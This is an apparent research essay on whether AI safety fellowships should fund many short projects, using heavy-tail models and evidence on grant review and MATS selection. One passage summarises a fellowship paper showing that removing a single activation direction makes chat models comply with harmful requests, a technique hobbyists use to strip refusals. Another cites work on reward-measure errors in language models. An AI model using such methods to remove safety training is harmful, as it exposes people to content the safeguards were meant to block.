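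The equivalent for research is to run short pilots, drop most of the ideas, and put more money into the few that look exceptional. The argument doesn't support turning every pilot into a paper. It also depends on a quick measure of success that is comparable across ideas, which Bing has and safety research mostly lacks. Fellowship extensions could serve as the second stage, but MATS grants most requests for them, so they filter out few projects.

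### How selection multiplies value

A heavy tail also makes choosing more valuable, because it widens the gap between a good project and a typical one. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the value V of a project is log-normal, so that ln V = μ + σZ, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The funder sees a selection signal S, which has the same distribution as Z and a correlation of ρ with it. The signal is uninformative at ρ = 0 and ranks the projects perfectly at ρ = 1. The funder accepts the top fraction q of projects, those with S above a cutoff s, which is 1.28 for the top 10%.

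The first step is to split Z into a part that the signal predicts and a part that it doesn't:

Z = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ε is a standard bell curve independent of S. The mean of e raised to a bell-curve variable is e^(mean + variance/2), so projects with a signal of exactly t have a mean value of

e^(μ + ρσt + σ²(1 − ρ²)/2)

A project with signal t has an expected impact of e^(ρσt − ρ²σ²/2) times the mean for all projects, which is e^(μ + σ²/2).

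It remains to average that factor over the accepted projects. If φ is the density of the standard bell curve, then e^(ρσt − ρ²σ²/2) × φ(t) equals φ(t − ρσ), which is the same curve shifted to the right by ρσ. The area of the shifted curve above the cutoff is Φ(ρσ − s), and dividing by the accepted fraction gives the multiplier:

mean value of accepted projects / mean value of all projects = Φ(ρσ − s) / q

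For a funder who accepts the top 10%, the multipliers are as follows:

| Spread of value | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| σ = 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| σ = 1.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| σ = 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

A signal with a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance in log-value, but with σ = 2, selecting on it makes 100 projects worth as much on average as 248 unselected ones. For a given accepted fraction, this multiplier depends only on the product ρσ, so doubling the spread σ raises it as much as doubling the correlation ρ.

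This creates a tension between the first two premises of the defense. When the tail is heavier, a signal has to be weaker before a funder can safely ignore it. Someone who argues from an extreme tail to indiscriminate funding therefore has to claim that ρ is almost exactly zero, not merely that hits are hard to predict. The value of ρ for research proposals is an empirical question.

In the model, the signal works as well among the best projects as it does elsewhere. Reviewers might instead be good at spotting hopeless proposals but bad at telling which unusual ideas are brilliant. A cautious panel that favors safe, competent plans could then raise the median value of projects while lowering the mean. In the ten-project example, dropping five failures saved $200,000 and lost only $50,000 of value. If the hit is among the five dropped, the lost value is $1,040,000. Dropping five projects is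 therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the hit is below about 15%. Choosing at random would lose it half the time, so the panel needs to be much better than chance at keeping the hit.

### What screening can cost

Screening takes time, and a funder pays for every application, including those it rejects. Let k be the cost of screening one application. A funder that accepts a fraction q screens 1/q applications for each project, which raises the cost per project from c to c + k/q. With a fixed budget and plenty of applicants, screening beats funding projects at random when the value multiplier exceeds the cost multiplier. That simplifies to

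k < c × (Φ(ρσ − s) − q)

With c = $40,000, q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the break-even screening cost is about $2,500 per application for σ = 1 and $5,900 for σ = 2. At $100 an hour, $2,500 would pay for 25 hours of expert time on each application. With a weaker signal (ρ = 0.1) and σ = 1.2, the break-even cost drops to about $900, and with no correlation it is zero.

Suppose the budget is $4 million and screening costs $1,000 per application. Without screening, the funder can pay for 100 projects at $40,000 each. With screening, the funder reads 800 applications and funds 80 projects at $50,000 each, including the cost of screening. Those 80 are worth as much as 131 unscreened projects if σ = 1, and 198 if σ = 2.

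A funder with enough money for every applicant faces a different comparison, because rejecting a project now saves its cost but loses whatever value it would have had. Screening then beats funding everything when

k < (1 − q) × c − (1 − Φ(ρσ − s)) × m

These limits depend on the mean project value m. If m equals the $40,000 cost of a project, the limits are the same as before. If m is $109,000, as in the ten-project example, accepting only the top 10% is worse than funding everyone, even if screening is free, because the rejected projects are together worth more than they cost. The funder should reject only projects whose expected value, given the signal, is below $40,000. With σ = 2 and ρ = 0.3, these are the bottom 8.5% of applicants, and identifying them is worth only about $750 per application.

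Selection therefore matters most when resources are scarce, and fellowship places clearly are. Many fellowships turn away nearly all of their applicants and already pay to screen them. For these programs, the relevant comparison is between adding places and spending more on choosing projects for the places they have.

Two costs are easy to leave out of k. One is the applicants' time, since at a 10% acceptance rate ten people write an application for every project funded. The other arises if the mentors also do the screening, because each hour they spend reading applications is time they could have spent with fellows, and that hour may be worth more than $100.

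### Judging a program by its first projects

Heavy tails also make it hard to tell from a program's record whether its projects are worth their cost on average. If one project in a hundred is a hit, a program of 30 projects has a 74% chance of producing no hits. It would need about 300 projects for a 95% chance of at least one.

The problem remains even if there is no sharp line between hits and failures. In a log-normal distribution with σ = 2, half of the total value comes from the top 2.3% of projects. A program of 30 projects has an even chance of containing none of these, in which case its average will usually be far below the distribution's mean. With σ = 1, half of the value comes from the top 16%, and 30 projects have less than a 1% chance of including none of those.

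The number of projects needed for a reliable average rises steeply with the spread. To get a standard error of 20% of the mean, a program would need about 43 projects if σ = 1, 80 if σ = 1.2 and 1,340 if σ = 2. For a power law with α = 2, the variance is infinite, so the average has no finite standard error however many projects the program runs. Azevedo and colleagues had 1,505 experiments from a single company, but so few were in the tail that their simplest estimates of its slope were sensitive to outliers.

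A short run of projects without a hit is therefore weak evidence about a program's hit rate. Suppose a funder thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. After 30 projects without a hit, the probability of the higher rate has only fallen from 50% to 43%. After 300, it is about 6%, so a long run without a hit is good evidence that the rate is the lower one.

An early hit can mislead in the other direction, by making a program look better than it is. If a program with a true hit rate of 1 in 100 happens to get a hit in its first ten projects, an estimate of its mean value based on that record could be up to ten times too high. That program is also the most likely to attract money to expand. An organization that defends its failures by saying that hits are rare should also be reluctant to cite its one success as proof that its approach works.

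### When the added projects are worse

The argument so far assumes that the next hundred projects are as good as the last hundred. The expected total is N × m only if m stays the same as N grows, and there are several reasons it might not.

The first comes from selection, because a funder who ranks applicants has to accept lower-ranked ones to expand. With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the top 10% of applicants have projects worth 2.5 times the average. The next 10% have projects worth 1.6 times the average, and the 20% after that only 1.2 times. If the signal is useless, quality doesn't fall as the program grows. So the second premise of the defense, that nobody can pick the winners, also supports the assumption that a program can grow without getting worse. A program that selects well has better projects, but it has less reason to expand because the projects it adds are worse than the ones it already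 has.

Mentors may also run short. Suppose a program runs 50 projects that cost $40,000 each and are worth $60,000 on average, for a net value of $1 million. It then doubles in size with the same mentors, so each fellow gets half the attention and the average value falls by 30% to $42,000. The total value rises from $3 million to $4.2 million, and the average project is still worth more than it costs. But the expansion cost $2 million and added only $1.2 million of value, so the net value has fallen to $200,000.

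This can go unnoticed in an average for a long time, so a funder should look at what the added projects contribute. In the mentoring example, that contribution includes the damage to the original 50 projects, which an evaluation of the new fellows alone would miss.

If only the best result counts, a smaller decline in quality can cancel the benefit of volume. Under the power law with α = 2, doubling the number of projects raises the expected best by about 41%, so a 29% fall in the value of every project cancels the gain. Under the exponential distribution, going from 100 to 200 projects raises the expected best by only 13%, so a 12% fall is enough to cancel it.

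Mentoring may also matter more for exceptional projects than for typical ones. Suppose an expansion leaves the median project unchanged but lowers σ from 1.7 to 1.5, because nobody has time to push a promising result further. The mean would fall by about 27%, but checking a handful of ordinary projects would not reveal the drop.

Good ideas can also become scarce. Jones interprets the tail exponent of the power law, α, as the rate at which good ideas get harder to find. With α = 2, doubling the value of the best idea takes four times as many attempts, and quadrupling it takes sixteen times as many. This happens even if the attempts don't get worse, because each new record is harder to beat. If mentors also hand out their best project ideas first, later fellows start from worse ones, and improving on the best idea takes even more attempts.

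But growth can sometimes improve quality. A larger program may attract better mentors or cover problems that nobody had worked on, and the calculation with 20 problems suggests that the benefit of covering new problems could be large. That benefit depends on the new places going to neglected problems, which a program has to arrange deliberately if its fellows and mentors would otherwise choose the same few topics.

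## Can important projects be recognized in advance?

The second premise of the defense is that nobody can predict which projects will produce the important results. This premise mixes three predictions: which people will do good work, which projects will succeed, and which finished papers will matter. The defense of volume depends on people being bad at predicting which projects will succeed, while filtering papers before publication only requires someone to judge finished work fairly well.

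### Predicting who will do good work

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. A scientist's most cited paper, judged by citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to be the first they published, the last, or any in between. They call this the random-impact rule, and they found it in six other disciplines.

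They also found lasting differences between scientists. In their model, the citations c of a paper are

c = Q × p

where Q belongs to the scientist and stays constant, and p varies from paper to paper with the same distribution for everyone. Both are log-normal. The variance of ln p is 0.93 and that of ln Q is 0.21, so Q accounts for about 18% of the variance in log citations. Being one standard deviation better than average multiplies a scientist's citations by about 1.6, while one standard deviation of luck multiplies them by 2.6. A funder who knew Q exactly could predict the log citations of a scientist's next paper with a correlation of 0.43. By the selection formula in the previous section, choosing the top tenth of scientists by Q would double the mean citations per paper.

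The model also implies that extra attempts are worth much more from some scientists than from others. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best one can be expected to reach 30 citations. For a scientist with a Q of 10, the expected figure for the best of 100 papers is 250. Doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the best paper of the low-Q scientist, but more than 50 to that of the high-Q scientist.

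The random-impact rule means only that a paper's position in a career doesn't predict its impact. People sometimes take it to mean that nobody can tell which project will be important, but the model's p includes everything that changes from one paper to the next, including the choice of problem. A knowledgeable reader of the proposal might have been able to judge some of that.

Fellowship applicants have short records, but Sinatra and colleagues need about 20 papers to estimate Q accurately. Under their model, an applicant's first two papers would predict the log citations of the next one with a correlation of about 0.24, even if the funder could wait ten years to count the citations. However, everyone in the main sample had stayed in physics for two decades. Applicants probably vary more in ability, which would make even a crude measure of it more useful.

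What Q measures is also unclear. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that similar data could arise without differences in talent if scientists cite papers at random and copy references from them. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) disputes that ability is constant, arguing that people have periods of unusually high impact. Sinatra and colleagues don't know how much of Q comes from a scientist's education or institution. If much of it comes from the institution, a fellow's Q may not carry over to a fellowship.

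Other predictions about people look better than they are. Dong and colleagues' predictions explained 92% of the variance in computer scientists' h-indices five years ahead (R² = 0.92). But an h-index can't fall, and the current h-index alone has a correlation of 0.93 with the value five years later.

Fellowships rely heavily on judgments about people. MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to be mentors and twelve advisors rated them. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some with lower ratings to keep the research diverse. The advisors were rating the mentors, though they could see what projects each mentor might supervise.

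### Predicting which projects will succeed

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give grant applications a percentile score, with lower scores being better. A 2015 analysis covered 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants from the same year and panel whose applicants had similar publication records, funding histories and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

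In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since applications with worse scores now rarely get funded. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variance in citations. If the agency could afford only half of them and chose by score, a grant in the top half by citations would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% led to no citations.

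These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Fang and colleagues' fit, average citations fall by 9.6 for each point the score rises, so a grant with a score of 3 would average 144 more citations than one with a score of 18, a difference of about half the average for the full dataset. Scores can predict a difference this large in the average and still explain almost none of the variance, because most of it comes from a few enormous citation counts. If citations are log-normal, a score that explains 1% of the variance in raw counts has a correlation of about 0.15 with their logarithm. Fang and colleagues didn't adjust for the year of the grant, though, so some of the slope may reflect changes over time in both scores and citation habits.

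A correlation of 0.15 is useful to a funder who cares about the average outcome, if screening is cheap, but review is still close to a lottery for an applicant who wants to know whether the panel will recognize a good proposal. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers might identify only the top 20% of proposals, with the agency then choosing among them at random or according to its priorities.

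AI research allows a more direct test of predictions about projects, because many papers compare several methods on the same benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from such papers and asked which had performed better. Twenty-five natural language processing researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Picking the most accurate researcher on each topic in hindsight raised this only to 60%.

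Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the literature. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, compared with 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas. So some information about the outcome was available beforehand, even though the experts failed to use it. However, the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, and the model got just seven more pairs right than they did.

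In that study, models without the special training did no better than guessing. More recent work is more encouraging. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites studies in which language models picked the better of two options more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small model reached 77.1% accuracy after training on similar pairs. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models ranked untried changes better when given the results of past experiments in the same setting, and the rank correlation rose by 0.27.

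All of these tests define success as a better score on a benchmark. A safety project can improve a score without mattering to anyone, and a project that fails to improve one can still reveal an important problem. The tests are therefore evidence against the claim that research outcomes are unpredictable, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict which projects will have a large impact.

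### Why the selected few are hard to rank

Fang and colleagues found weaker predictions partly because of range restriction, since they looked only at the applications that reviewers had liked best. Once a panel has used a signal to reject most applicants, the rest have similar values of it, so it can't explain much of how their outcomes differ.

Suppose a signal has a correlation of ρ with later success among all applicants. Let u be the standard deviation of the signal among those selected, divided by its standard deviation in the whole pool. If both variables follow bell curves, the correlation among those selected is

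r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For its summer 2026 program, MATS offered places to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. If it had taken the top 5.5% on one signal, the signal's standard deviation among the fellows would be 0.38 times that in the pool (u = 0.38). A correlation of 0.5 in the pool would shrink to 0.21 among the fellows, and one of 0.3 would shrink to 0.12. A correlation has a standard error of about 0.13 in a sample of 60 fellows, so someone studying the fellows could easily conclude that the signal was worthless. Yet with ρ = 0.5 and a spread in project value of σ = 1.2, the fellows' projects would be worth 2.9 times the pool average.

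The figures for that intake come from an analysis of MATS selection dated May 2026, which also looks at how well applications predict later results. The analysis is unsigned, apparently machine-generated, and not an official MATS publication, so its numbers can illustrate the problem but shouldn't be treated as conclusive evidence.

The analysis measures several predictions by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An overall application score predicted which applicants at least one mentor's group would rank. Its AUC was 0.82 in the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the final stage. Range restriction would produce such a drop. Being ranked is only a step in selection, so these results don't show that the score predicts which fellows later do good work.

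*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that, among fellows already in the program, application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25%, but two of the three cohorts exceed that. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for whether a fellow later published. Both analyses tested their models on the same fellows used to fit them, which makes the predictions look better than they would for new applicants. The samples are also small. For one cohort of 26 fellows, the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.54 to 0.94.

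The closest thing to a forecast about projects is the grade reviewers gave each fellow's research plan. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations between these grades and publication of −0.04 to +0.08. The correlations with mentors' ratings were a little higher, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. These results offer only limited support for the second premise, because the fellows had all passed a severe selection and the most recent cohort had had about six months to publish. Publication counts also don't distinguish a forgettable paper from a hit.

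The analysis recommends that MATS drop its coding test or give it less weight, because the test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings afterward. Range restriction makes this recommendation doubtful. If selectors considered the test, applicants with low scores needed other strengths to get in, and those strengths could hide a real benefit of coding skill among the fellows. A program could check this by ignoring the test for a random subset of applicants and seeing how those it admits perform.

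### Judging finished papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 test, in which the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 test, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with 35% if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 77% if decisions had been random.

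The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The correlation of 0.59 between the committees' average scores would lead us to expect about seven. Part of the shortfall may be because conferences also consider how many people would be interested in a talk.

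Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and log citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

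Range restriction can explain some of this difference. If the correlation were 0.3 among all submissions, we would expect about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones, which make up only the top quarter. The observed correlation among accepted papers is only 0.05, so reviewers probably do find strong papers harder to rank. They did slightly better when asked directly whether a paper could have a major impact (a correlation of 0.16). Their confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better still, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to review and to use.

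The 2015 analysis of NIH grants found the reverse. Scores were most informative among the best applications, and they did not help screen out papers with few citations. But the dataset included only funded grants, so the panels had already rejected most of the weak proposals. The NIH and NeurIPS results are compatible if reviewers can recognize clearly bad work, but they don't establish how well reviewers can identify exceptional work.

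A publication filter can work with quite poor predictions of papers' value if it removes only a few papers, but a strict filter needs good predictions. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the log of a paper's value. Dropping the lower half of papers by score would lose about 20% of the papers in the top 1% by value, which is a serious loss if the top 1% holds much of the total value. Dropping only the lowest tenth would lose between 1% and 2% of them.

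Citations are also a harsh test of whether reviewers can filter out weak papers. Wrong or poorly supported claims are already in a paper when a reviewer reads it, while its influence depends on what other people do over several years. None of the NeurIPS correlations measures how well reviewers detect errors.

Authors may not be able to do this filtering alone. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. An outside reader would at least have less reason to be optimistic about a paper.

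### Signals with extreme errors

The selection formula assumes that a signal's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If they do, a stricter cutoff always raises the expected value of the chosen projects. But some signals have occasional errors so large that a stricter cutoff doesn't always raise it.

Being more selective can make the result worse even when a reviewer is right 99% of the time. Suppose 1,000 projects have true values between 0 and 10, with an average of 1. A reviewer scores 990 of them perfectly but overestimates each of the other ten by 100 because of something misleading, such as a bug that produces a spectacular early result. If these flaws are unrelated to true value, a funder who takes the top ten scores gets exactly those ten projects, with an average value of about 1, which is no better than choosing at random. A funder who takes the top 100 gets the same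 ten projects plus the 90 best of the rest, so the average value is higher.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyzes this problem for language models trained on an imperfect measure of what people want. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary, so a very high score may combine an ordinary true value with an extreme error. The paper proves that in many cases, optimizing hard for such a measure is no better than not optimizing at all. In other cases, the true value keeps rising despite the errors. The paper does not discuss research funding, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who picks the highest scores.

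Which case applies depends on whether the projects' true value or the reviewers' errors have the heavier tail. If true value is very heavy-tailed and the errors are modest, an extreme score probably belongs to a highly valuable project, so the first premise of the defense, if true, makes strict selection safer. If both are heavy-tailed but the errors are more so, most of the highest scores will be mistakes, though the few highly valuable projects among them may still justify the search.

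Nobody has measured how heavy-tailed these errors are for safety research. Expert ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 can't be far off for any one project, because the scale has a maximum. Early citations and online attention have no such limit, and they can snowball for reasons unrelated to quality. Effect sizes from small experiments can also be very wrong, so a program that gives more money to the projects with the most impressive pilot results should repeat those experiments first.

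## Do many small projects produce more than fewer large ones?

If funders can only partly tell which projects will succeed, spreading money over many projects looks sensible. Science agencies face the same choice, and most comparisons of their small and large grants favor smaller ones, or at least find little reason for very large ones. But fellowship projects are unusual mainly because they are short, and a grant's length may matter more than its size.

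### Small and large grants

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who held grants from Canada's natural sciences council. They compared each person's funding over about four years with the impact of the papers from that period, using the formula

I = a × F^b

where I is impact, F is funding, and a and b are constants. If b is 1, twice the money buys twice the impact. If b is below 1, returns diminish, and two half-size grants produce 2^(1 − b) times as much as one full grant. The estimates of b were:

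| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Most of these estimates favor splitting grants, but the case is weakest for total citations. Taken at face value, the citation estimates imply that splitting would raise citations by about 20% in biology and ecology and lower them by 9% in chemistry. None of the three differs reliably from 1, the value at which splitting makes no difference.

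Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact, so researchers with the same grant had very different results. A grant twice as large was associated with 58% more citations for a researcher's best paper. But that paper still had 14% fewer citations on average than the best paper from a random pair of researchers who each had half the money. The pair benefits from the variation between researchers because it has two chances at a highly cited paper. If the citations of people's best papers follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.1, the better of two researchers' best papers typically has about 86% more citations than a single researcher's best paper at the same funding level, which is enough to outweigh the 58%.

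Other studies mostly had similar results. Mongeon (2016) looked at 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that concentrating money on an elite generally brought diminishing returns. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications, 19 of which measured how results varied with grant size. In 17 of these, larger grants did no better, did worse, or brought flat or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits from larger grants but didn't check whether those benefits diminished.

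The thresholds varied widely. In one study of American medical grants, labs gained only modestly from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and their output fell above about $750,000. In another, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. Fortin and Currie saw hints of a lower limit at around $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but had too little data to be sure.

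None of this evidence comes from experiments. The review found 24 studies of funding and performance, none of which assigned grants at random. Ten correlated funding with results without adjusting for differences between the researchers. Most of the literature concerns North America, and biomedicine is the most studied field.

### Questions that small projects can't answer

A more basic objection is that counting papers and citations favors easy questions. *Small science for the win?*, a blog post responding to Fortin and Currie (2013), gives the example of the Higgs boson, whose discovery needed enormous machines and thousands of people but took only a handful of papers to describe. Dividing the $13.25 billion cost among 3,000 separate teams would have produced far more papers but would not have found the particle. If harder projects need larger grants and yield fewer papers, the data will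 show diminishing returns to grant size even when the large grants are worth the money.

This objection is stronger for physics than for the Canadian data. Fortin and Currie point out that the council expected most applications to have normal research costs, so differences in difficulty probably explain only a little of the result. The blog post also supports many small grants as part of a mixed strategy, because reviewers are bad at predicting success and making more grants reduces the role of luck.

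For AI safety, the objection applies to questions that need months of engineering, access to a company's systems, or a model trained from scratch. A program of short projects will rarely answer these. It could produce excellent work on other questions while not addressing the most important ones, and a count of its papers wouldn't show this.

Fellowships also differ from the grants in these studies. MATS spends $39,000 on one fellow's stipend and computing for twelve weeks, a rate of about $169,000 a year, of which $104,000 is for computing. The Canadian grants covered running costs, not the professor's own salary, and typically lasted for years. A study showing that professors can do good work on modest annual budgets is therefore weak evidence about whether newcomers can do it in three months.

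### Longer funding and freedom to fail

The best-known evidence on the length of funding is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compares biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. HHMI funds people rather than specific projects, gives them five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are tied to particular projects and are harder to renew after a failure.

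Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% of citations by 96%. They estimated that it also raised the number of flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper, by 35%.

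Hits and flops both increased in absolute numbers, and people often cite this as evidence that they come together. But dividing the estimates shows that the share of papers that became hits rose by about 41%, while the share that flopped hardly changed. The investigators produced more flops mainly because they produced more papers.

The study can't show which feature of HHMI funding mattered. The investigators had more time, more freedom to change direction and more room to fail, and many also had more money. HHMI may also have picked people who were about to do their best work, although the rise in flops is some evidence against that. The results don't contradict Fortin and Currie, because giving a professor a larger grant is different from giving a scientist five secure years.

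Fellows' career incentives weaken the argument that occasional hits justify very short projects. A program that runs a hundred projects can tolerate 95 failures, but each fellow has only one project and needs something to show for it when applying for jobs. A sensible fellow may therefore choose a question that will probably yield a modest paper in twelve weeks. If all the fellows do this, the program gets a hundred safe projects, and its tolerance for failure doesn't produce the heavy tail it expected. Extensions reduce this pressure by giving many MATS fellows about a year, but fellows still have to choose a project while their place is temporary.

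### Quick decisions

Funders can also save money by making decisions quickly, whatever the size or length of the grants. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research. Applicants could fill in the form in less than half an hour, and in the first rounds the program promised an answer within 48 hours. It gave out more than $50 million in about 260 grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

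In a later survey by the founders of Fast Grants, 64% of recipients who answered said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said it sped up their work by a few months. One early grant went to the Yale group behind SalivaDirect, a saliva test for COVID-19. The group had other backers too, including the National Basketball Association, so Fast Grants was only partly responsible for the test.

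Fast Grants shows that a funder can distribute large sums after very light screening and get useful work. It doesn't show that light screening picks projects as well as a slower process would, because nobody compared the two on the same applications. Universities had also done much of the screening already, since the program was for established researchers with labs. Many of them had relevant work under way, and fellowship organizers can't assume the same of newcomers.

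### What twelve weeks can produce

Some fellowship projects have become influential. One is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues, which came out of the MATS program of winter 2023–24. The team compared the internal activity of chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and took the average difference as a single direction. In 13 openly available models, removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The fellows posted their first results in April 2024, about a month after the program ended, and the full paper in June.

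Other researchers quickly took it up, and hobbyists turned it into a popular way of removing refusals from open models, called "abliteration". In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can control refusal, so the original claim was too simple. The paper was very influential, but it is harder to say how much it reduced risk. It helped researchers understand how fragile safety training is, but also gave people an easy way to remove that training.

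*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky and colleagues, began in the summer 2023 MATS program. It uses a similar average difference to push a model toward or away from a behavior, such as flattering the user. The paper appeared that December and became a standard reference on steering. The following year, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors more widely and found that their effects varied greatly between inputs and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

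So a short project can start important work. Both projects used existing models, needed only modest experiments, and had mentors who knew which questions were open. Both took longer than the program to become papers. People remember them because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often such projects succeed. In the discussion of the audit of 17 talent programs, a participant arguing MATS's side said the program's most important results, including field-defining research and new organizations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after it ends. If so, the twelve weeks are better understood as the start of a longer project, and a program that ended all support at that point would probably produce fewer important results.

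### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program in which newcomers do research in teams. A critic reviewed the papers listed in its organizers' fundraising appeal and found that all but two were from 2021 or earlier. Of the two later papers, one was in what the critic called a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop. The critic thought this was poor output for a program whose latest round had 52 participants.

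The critic also objected to counting how many people the camp had turned into researchers. They argued that because impact is heavy-tailed, the right measure is the total value of the research produced. Since the camp had so little direct output, that would mean counting what recent alumni went on to publish, which the critic didn't have time to do.

One organizer accepted that the heavy tail mattered but said that most of the camp's value came from training. The list covered only the projects' direct output, and many alumni had published a lot since. The organizer added that the camp had some very successful alumni, and that having none would have counted heavily against it, but was less sure whether those alumni would have succeeded anyway.

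A second organizer questioned the focus on papers, saying that the camp did not aim for prestigious venues, that its teams had produced about 50 research outputs, counting forum posts, and that most groundbreaking safety research had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. The critic replied that peer review is at least a basic check on whether work is new, clear and competent.

They also disagreed about how much work one forum post had taken. The critic estimated 24 person-weeks and thought the post somewhat weaker than one of their own, which had taken nine weeks and wasn't quite good enough to publish. A member of the team estimated 12 to 15 person-weeks and pointed out that the team were beginners working about ten hours a week. Even the lower figure equals twelve weeks of work by one full-time fellow.

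Both sides agreed that a few successes matter most, but disagreed about whether to look for them among papers or people. The organizer's focus on people is reasonable, but it makes the camp's record much harder to assess, because a career takes years to judge and has many causes, while readers can judge a paper soon after it appears.

The organizer's example of a successful alumnus was Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Both programs may have been necessary, in which case each can truthfully claim all of Apollo as its counterfactual impact, and a funder who adds up those claims will count Apollo twice.

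### Are the papers a by-product of training?

The random-impact rule from Sinatra and colleagues supports the training defense. If every paper in a career is equally likely to be the most cited, the first of a fellow's 20 papers has a 5% chance of being the most cited. Most of a successful fellow's value would then come after the fellowship, so a program could be excellent even if the papers it produced were forgettable.

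However, this defense does not support the original argument for producing many papers. If the point is to train people, a program should choose the projects that teach the most, which may mean replicating someone else's experiment or abandoning an idea after a month. The program also has no particular reason to publish the results. It needs evidence that fellows later do better research than they otherwise would have.

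Papers may still be useful as credentials. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and asked those who had got past the first round of a job application how the program had helped. 49% said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them what MATS calls legible career capital, meaning achievements that an employer can recognize. One respondent wrote that their new skills and a workshop paper they produced led directly to a job. Fellowship papers may therefore be valuable partly because they help employers choose whom to hire, but this benefits the field only if employers hire better people as a result.

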